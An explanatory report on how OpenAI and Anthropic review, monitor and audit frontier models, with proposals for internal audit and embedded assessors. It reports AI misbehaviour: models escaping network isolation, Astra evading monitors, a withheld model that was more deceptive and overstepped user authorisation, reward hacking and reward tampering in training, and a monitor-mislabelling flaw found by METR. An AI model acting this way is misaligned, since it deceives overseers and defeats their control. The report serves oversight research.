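On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused some internal development, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* reported. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

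From then on, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

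It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its framework, which requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate standards. OpenAI halted part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. In its defence, the August rating was only preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI was setting new requirements as it went along. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The people judging whether Astra's safeguards were adequate were therefore also setting the standard for adequacy, under pressure from a delayed launch.

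OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

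In tests based on the July incident, staff gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, very difficult hacking tasks. They also planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether the models would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

However, the new model, Astra, was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. This makes the good test results less reassuring.

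The same overview introduced a requirement that staff complete a "blocking" alignment evaluation before OpenAI starts using a model internally. The evaluation checks whether the model behaves as intended. The overview does not name anyone who can waive the requirement.

### A second incident and a withheld model

On 20 September another research model got past network restrictions during training and gained limited internet access. The new isolation rules had evidently not been enough. OpenAI did at least respond by stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's later disclosure.

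Eight days later OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Jain said it had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, and replaced the withheld model with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

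This is good evidence that poor test results could stop a launch at OpenAI, even after the changes to the preparedness team. By contrast, Google released Bard even though its reviewers had recommended blocking it. But OpenAI has not made clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended withholding the model or executives decided themselves, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

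OpenAI also set out a plan that day to document safety during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational. Staff would have to justify continuing a run while they could still stop it with little loss.

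### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time. He explained why in early October in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent about three and a half years at the company, overseen the reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

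Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures get worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of protection. He also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices "when we aren't looking", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

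OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators.

Both sides can cite the events of that summer. OpenAI twice stopped training because a model had already reached systems it should not have, which is the trial and error that Robinson objects to. But it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before customers could use it. Robinson criticises OpenAI's pace and culture, not a particular skipped review. More reviews would only partly address this criticism, since staff who expect to fix problems later may also be too optimistic when they review a model.

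### Three stages of review

On 18 November OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and runs them in several layers of isolation. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out of this isolation, so that staff can find weaknesses first. When employees start using a model for their work, they can give it access to the internet, internal messages, code and company infrastructure. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. This monitoring now covers all internal deployments that use tools.

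OpenAI also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Together with the alert targets from August, it should let staff stop a serious problem about an hour after the monitors find it. In July, OpenAI took a week to learn of a serious problem. A fast team of agents can still do a lot in an hour, and the monitors will not alert staff at all if the model evades them.

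The Safety Advisory Group reviews every deployment that the Preparedness Framework covers, but its role in the earlier stages is less certain. OpenAI says its decisions at those stages "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. If the research team can decide whether to consult the group, the first two gates amount to embedded review, and the people who want to continue a training run may also be the ones who approve it.

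### Models that never reach the release gate

A release gate could not have protected Hugging Face directly, because nobody was proposing to release the model that attacked it. It could have helped only if OpenAI had applied the safeguards it built for customers to its research as well.

Strict release rules can make the internal problem worse. Staff can keep using a model that fails its release review unless another rule prevents it. If the rules for internal use are much looser, a company also has a reason to keep its most capable models internal. Business Today, summarising an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people, says that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly far more capable than their public ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

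The mismatch is greatest for AI self-improvement, because a company's own laboratory is the most obvious place for a model to speed up AI research. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, which might weaken the safety measures on later models. Yet the 2025 framework lists only security controls for this ability at the High level. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI released, which does not rule out that an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

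OpenAI's leaders now want to tie some checks to a model's capability instead of its release. Around the start of December, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This requirement would apply to a research model that a company never planned to sell.

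The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is convenient because staff can calculate it during training, before the model can do much. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without reaching the next limit. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits, so for now OpenAI would judge its own proof.

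## Anthropic: a responsible officer and review before internal use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who runs its safety policy. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether the risks of its models are acceptable, so the officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold models back regardless of what competitors do, and its written rules for internal models mostly require an explanation after staff have started using the models.

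### Who approves, who objects and who is told

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and covers only catastrophic risks. Its central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy.

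The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the directors, usually hear about the decision afterwards.

| | Role in a Risk Report | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and officer | Approve it and any plans that depend on it | Propose changes to the policy |
| Board | Is told; must approve in one special case | Approves changes to the policy |
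| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Is told; must approve in the same special case | Can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| Staff | Comment on the draft; at least 200 read the full text | Can report breaches anonymously |

A report needs a second approval if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The second approval makes sense because a company with careless competitors could use this argument to justify almost anything. But the chief executive and the responsible officer prepare the decision, and they could avoid the second approval by describing the risk as low in absolute terms.

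The officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy and investigates reported breaches. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and it does not bar the officer from also building models. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer.

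Staff cannot stop a model, but their objections reach the board and the Trust, which receive the internal feedback along with the report. This rule would make it harder to leave out a recommendation like the one to block Bard, which Google's leaders may never have seen. Employees can also complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the officer.

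### The promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, though this never strictly meant an automatic halt. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. This duty applied regardless of what others were doing.

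The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to follow alone. It now commits itself to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
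- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic's first commitment does not apply because it has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because a competitor is careless. Anthropic may therefore continue, although it would have to justify this in a Risk Report. A promise to pause would matter most in a close race like this one, with at least one careless company.

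Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi answers that Anthropic broke its old promises, which many people had relied on when making important decisions. He treats the new policy as a flexible plan.

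Anthropic's argument is reasonable when applied to a pause by one company, but its competitors can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the new reports let Anthropic declare the industry's risk unacceptably high even if it does not pause itself. Such a declaration would be useful to governments, though it would not reduce the risk by itself.

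The company can still pause voluntarily, and did so in the summer of 2026 after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped some security evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training on unreleased models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei has also cited the delay of the company's Mythos model in reply to critics. These decisions show that Anthropic will accept some delay without a rule requiring it, though a partial pause of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping while a competitor takes the lead.

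### Checks before staff use a model

The policy has no release gate specifically for internal use. The officer's power to approve "relevant" decisions could cover internal use, but the policy doesn't define which decisions are relevant. Its clearer duties apply once staff are using a model. If Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

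In practice, Anthropic also reviews models before using them internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a "pre-internal-deployment review process" in its assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has promised to maintain the safeguards it describes in these reports or disclose noteworthy changes. The review process is therefore somewhat binding, but the company could presumably weaken it without the board vote needed to amend the policy.

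Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It covers, among other things, how well the model could keep secrets and reason without writing its reasoning down. Both abilities would help a model evade the people monitoring it. In a report under the new policy, Anthropic also said that an internal Stress-Testing Team, other technical employees and some outside reviewers could see passages withheld from the public. It asks those reviewers whether withholding the passages was appropriate.

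Once staff start using a model, Anthropic relies on monitoring. Automated systems examine records of its coding agents' actions, and the most autonomous agents run in isolated environments or under classifiers that can block an action. Another automated check reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

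Anthropic also found in the spring that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded or penalised for its written reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research lists earlier cases affecting Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the Opus 4.6 error. The criticism is fair because a review before internal use depends partly on reading the model's reasoning, and this mistake makes that reasoning less trustworthy.

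Thezvi reports a broader objection from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI, by contrast, now requires staff to complete an alignment evaluation before internal use begins.

### What a company-wide report can find

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, when it releases a model. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

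The August report described "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to sell. Staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. A review process that applied only to releases would not have covered Model 2.

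In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. The rating applies to the company's whole situation, including its monitoring and how much work it gives models, so it can rise even when no model is awaiting approval.

The report also disclosed a failure that release reviews had not caught. Since May 2025 Anthropic had released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers did not run on platforms used by contractors until April 2026. An approval based on the public product's safeguards would have been sound only for the public product. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic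 was disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself.

The reports can lag well behind internal use. The August report came out on the 14th and covered the period to 15 July. If reports are six months apart and each stops 30 days before publication, a model that staff begin using just after one cut-off date could go about seven months without appearing in a report. The 30-day rule shortens this wait only once Anthropic has decided that a model is unusually risky.

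### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's main threshold for stronger measures is the automation of AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely.

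Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. The threshold would therefore require roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. In July Anthropic clarified that AI tools do not count if they only keep progress from slowing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that model has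 not met the threshold, although the assessment is uncertain.

Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear which duties now apply. The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and it defines that term model by model. A company that expects to cross that threshold soon, but has no model that has done so, could argue that the review requirement does not apply yet. Anthropic could remove the doubt by applying the stricter rules from the date of its announcement.

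### Faulty training environments

Some problems begin in training, long before anyone proposes to use the model. In reinforcement learning, a model trains in thousands of environments, each with a task and a way of scoring the result. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In February 2026 staff noticed signs of this while training Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these behaviours, and changed the environments. With the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, staff did not detect a tendency to reward hack until late in training.

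Teams were soon producing new environments faster than reviewers could check them, so in April Anthropic froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the monitoring system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in active use, for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. It put them back into use only after they were repaired and passed a new review. Both figures come from Anthropic's own account.

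Individual teams may not see the danger of faulty environments. Suppose 50 teams each contribute 20 environments, two of them faulty. Two may not seem urgent to any one team, but the model trains on all 100 faulty environments. Reviewers at a release gate would find this coordination failure late. They might notice that the finished model cheats, but they would not know which environments had taught it to, and correcting it could mean repeating weeks of training.

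Anthropic tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the original model nor the public models in the same security simulations behaved as badly. The experiment used a higher share of bad environments than ordinary training, so it cannot show how much harm the 10% did in ordinary training.

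The new review still depends on people accepting its results. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of failing to act responsibly while racing each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he gave up his equity to leave. He said models were becoming harder to monitor and that their awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact" of the work.

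Two current employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, as Fortune (2026) reported. Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Senior staff could say this openly and keep their jobs, which counts in Anthropic's favour, but their statements also show that Coxon's concerns were not limited to one disaffected employee.

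Anthropic had not issued a corporate response when TNW published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Four days after the researcher resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

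Coxon's complaint was about the AI race, so it did not depend on showing that anyone had skipped a review. Amodei largely agrees about the race but wants companies and governments to coordinate to slow it. Until they do, Anthropic's responsible officer and its chief executive must decide how much risk to accept. Meanwhile, METR finds that the company is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

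## Internal audit and embedded outside assessors

Anthropic's responsible officer both interprets the safety policy and investigates breaches of it. A bank would normally give these jobs to different people, under an arrangement called the three lines of defence. Several researchers want AI companies to adopt something similar, with auditors who report to the board. More recent proposals also include independent assessors who work inside the company's offices.

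### The three lines of defence

The arrangement divides responsibility for a risk among three groups:

- Frontline staff take the risk and must manage it. In an AI company they are the researchers and product teams who build and launch models.
- Risk staff set the rules, advise the builders and challenge their decisions.
- Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Most of these companies' review bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, do the work of risk staff. Few companies have described auditors who check that work.

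Risk staff can easily lose their independence if they report to the head of product, who sets their pay and budget and whose own success depends on launches. They can still object in writing, but their boss can soften the objection before the chief executive sees it, or give the next review to someone more agreeable. The directors may see a risk team on the organisation chart and assume it is working. Meta comes close to this arrangement, since its director of alignment and risk works under the executive who leads the model builders.

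NASA sets a stricter standard, according to *Who Can Say No?*. If a software failure could endanger astronauts, a separate team with its own managers and budget must check the software. A risk team under the head of product would fail the management and budget requirements, however good its engineers were.

Independence can also leave risk staff knowing too little. In an interview study reported by Enterprise Risk (2020), some interviewees said frontline staff did not see themselves as part of the system. Others found it hard to keep risk management independent, partly because frontline and risk staff did not know the same things. This gap is probably worse in AI, where the people who trained a model may be the only ones who know what problems they noticed during training.

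Banks have used the three lines for years, with mixed results. A British parliamentary inquiry in 2013 found that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", in a passage quoted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?*. Starling, which sells risk tools to banks, quotes the Bank for International Settlements as similarly complaining that failures of internal control had contributed to scandals and near-bankruptcies despite banks' enthusiasm for the model. Risk managers called it too formalised in *Three lines of defence model comes under attack*. Another trade-press article, *The three lines of defence*, blamed regulators for enforcing it so rigidly that firms concentrated on style.

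Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, proposed strengthening the model for banks and insurers. According to a summary by Digital Finance Analytics, one of their concerns was the limits of internal audit, which they thought external auditors could help overcome.

These criticisms do not prove that banks would have done better without the three lines, because so many banks used them that there is little to compare. But the criticisms are a good reason to distrust an organisation chart. Schuett raised the same worry about his own proposal in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), noting that an organisation may care more about being seen to be audited than about the substance of the audit.

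### A plan for auditors at AI companies

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described how internal audit could work at a frontier AI company. A chief auditor would draw up a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. The company would then have to decide what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they work and which records they see.

Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or how the company makes decisions. Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release and produces results that soon go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Checks on systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid longer, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. Checks on decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss what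 happens in practice. Equifax, an American credit agency, kept written risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet left known security flaws unpatched. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all three.

They prefer a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company well and can see secrets without taking them outside it, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also be trying to sell the company consulting services, and the company would have to share more sensitive information with it. The arrangement can change over time. The British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced auditors in 2018 and had mostly in-house ones by 2024.

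In most industries, auditors look at high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. That is slow for AI, where a company with a major release every 110 days would release about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for decision-making, which changes slowly, and more frequent ones for the areas that change fastest. After an incident, auditors could complete a limited review in six to eight weeks. Software could check some controls continuously. More frequent audits take more of the safety staff's time, which leaves them less time to fix the problems that auditors find.

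The choice of records largely determines how much an audit is worth.

| Records | What auditors can establish | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide | Low |
| Procedures, system documentation | Whether the controls are well designed | Moderate |
| Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
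| Model weights, logs, test results | Whether the technical controls work | Highest |

An auditor who sees only a company's policies can confirm only that it has rules, which is rarely in doubt. Deeper access carries a security risk, because a thief who obtained the model's weights could use it without any safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms with no outside network connection, and access that expires after a set time. If the company still withholds something important, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain why.

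Access, independence and security are hard to achieve together. Gomez and colleagues would allow a company to show its most sensitive records only to its own auditors, while outside specialists rely on written answers and checklists. This protects the secrets, but the outsiders have to trust employees on the matters where an independent opinion would be most valuable.

Companies may find it harder to hire auditors than to design the role. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites broad expert support for internal audit at these companies, but notes that few people know both AI and auditing. This shortage will matter more because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

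### Matching models to decisions

In one of the simplest and most useful audits, the auditors compare a list of every model the company has trained and used with the list of review decisions, then investigate each model that has no matching decision.

They should match the models by a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a model's weights and changes if anyone alters them. Names are unreliable because a team can keep training a model after its review without renaming it. One test that Gomez and colleagues list is whether the company deployed the same version that passed safety testing.

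Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff or customers used 40 models in a year and the company recorded 34 review decisions. The auditors find that 31 models match a decision. Nine models and three decisions are left over. An auditor who had compared only the totals would have gone looking for six missing reviews. Following up the nine models produces these results:

| What happened | Models | Type of failure |
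|---|---|---|
| The team trained the model further after its review | 3 | Bypass if the rules required a new review, otherwise a coverage gap |
| The rules did not require a review | 4 | Coverage gap |
| The rules required a review and nobody held one | 2 | Bypass |

The three leftover decisions belong to earlier versions of the models in the top row.

The auditors should make their own list of models rather than rely on the teams for it. A team that forgot to send a model for review may also have forgotten to register it, and a team that is hiding a model won't register it. The auditors can use the records of the computing cluster, the storage system and the servers that run models for users. If they found 40 models and the teams had registered only 38, they would start with the other two.

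Even a complete list of weights would not have been enough to catch some of the failures in earlier cases. The employees who edited Grok's system prompt did not change its weights, so the list should also include prompts and tools. In the India test, Microsoft was reportedly running OpenAI's model in Microsoft's search engine, so auditors at OpenAI could have found the test only with Microsoft's records.

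A poor decision will pass this audit if it was recorded properly. Google's senior leaders approved Bard's limited launch, and several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, so both would count as matches. Auditors have to read the files to find such cases. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for models that a company deployed despite documented safety concerns, which could reveal that someone overruled an objection. This works only if the objection is still in the file. If a manager did remove the recommendation against launching Bard, auditors would have needed the earlier draft.

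The comparison is easy to repeat because the auditors need only hashes and dates. If they ran it once a year, a model that skipped review could go unnoticed for up to a year, and for six months on average. A program that ran it every night would find the model within a day.

### Assessors from outside

Internal auditors still work for the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that companies also give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, usually at a desk in the company's offices. Regulators in other industries already station staff inside the companies they oversee. The American nuclear regulator has at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps permanent staff inside the largest ones.

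Two trials in 2026 show why access matters. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix another flaw, which had left some agents unmonitored.

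The second trial followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six, working through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. The assessors could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and OpenAI could redact almost anything that was not already public.

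Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a company and its assessors should settle before they begin.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do the assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended |
| How do they get information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
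| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Written terms on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months, with redactions only for narrow reasons |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body |

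Companies have reason to hesitate over embedding outside assessors, who may overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor, or may find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues would protect trade secrets through vetting, company-owned laptops and a waiting period before an assessor can work for a competitor. They acknowledge that companies will mostly have to accept the legal risk, because finding such problems is the purpose of the assessment.

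Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access, and Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. These commitments are voluntary, and companies may be most eager for assessments when they expect good results. Assessors who stay for years may also grow too close to the staff. Most importantly, an assessor under this proposal can report a danger to the board and publish it later, but cannot stop a model.

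*Who Can Say No?*, published in October, objects to this last point. Anthropic has compared its plan to bank supervision, but a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. The essay calls for a shared fund to pay the outsiders and a contract that lets them halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run. But even strong powers can go unused. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

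### A map, a register and two numbers

*Who Can Say No?* begins with things a company could publish by itself, because a contract would take time to negotiate. One is a governance map, which lists who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. Such a map would already help at Google DeepMind, whose framework does not make clear which of three councils must approve a dangerous model.

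A company could also keep a decision register. For each important decision, it would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The challenge must come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on what is decided. The public would see a summary that names the person who made the decision. The challenger's name would stay private, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it.

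The register would give auditors something to check models against and would show when someone had been overruled. It could also make people too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The essay proposes judging people on whether they considered the evidence and answered the warnings, even if things later went wrong. This standard is fair but may be hard to maintain after a disaster, when the public knows who gave the approval.

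For each new generation of model, the company would also publish how long the model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review planned in advance. Suppose a company finishes a model every 110 days and its only review team needs 150 days for each. The team would start reviewing the second model 40 days late and the fifth 160 days late, after the company had finished the sixth. The essay calls unresolved questions carried from one model to the next "review debt".

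Neither number measures safety, since a review's length does not determine its quality. A company could also improve its figures by recording a later start date for building or by narrowing the review. The numbers would still help outsiders see whether reviewers were falling behind, provided the company kept its definitions the same. Three of the four people who wrote the essay work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

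### How companies score

Two assessments give some idea of current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the written policies of 12 companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher drafted the risk governance scores, and two others checked them. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index used a broader range of evidence, including a company survey. Seven experts graded nine companies, and the institute averaged their grades.

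| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | SaferAI: internal audit | Index: governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | B |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | C |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | F |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | C- |

The median score for risk governance was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit because its framework mentions independent auditors, though it is unclear whether they examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedures. A company that copied the best commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the low scores reflect a failure to adopt practices that a competitor has already promised.

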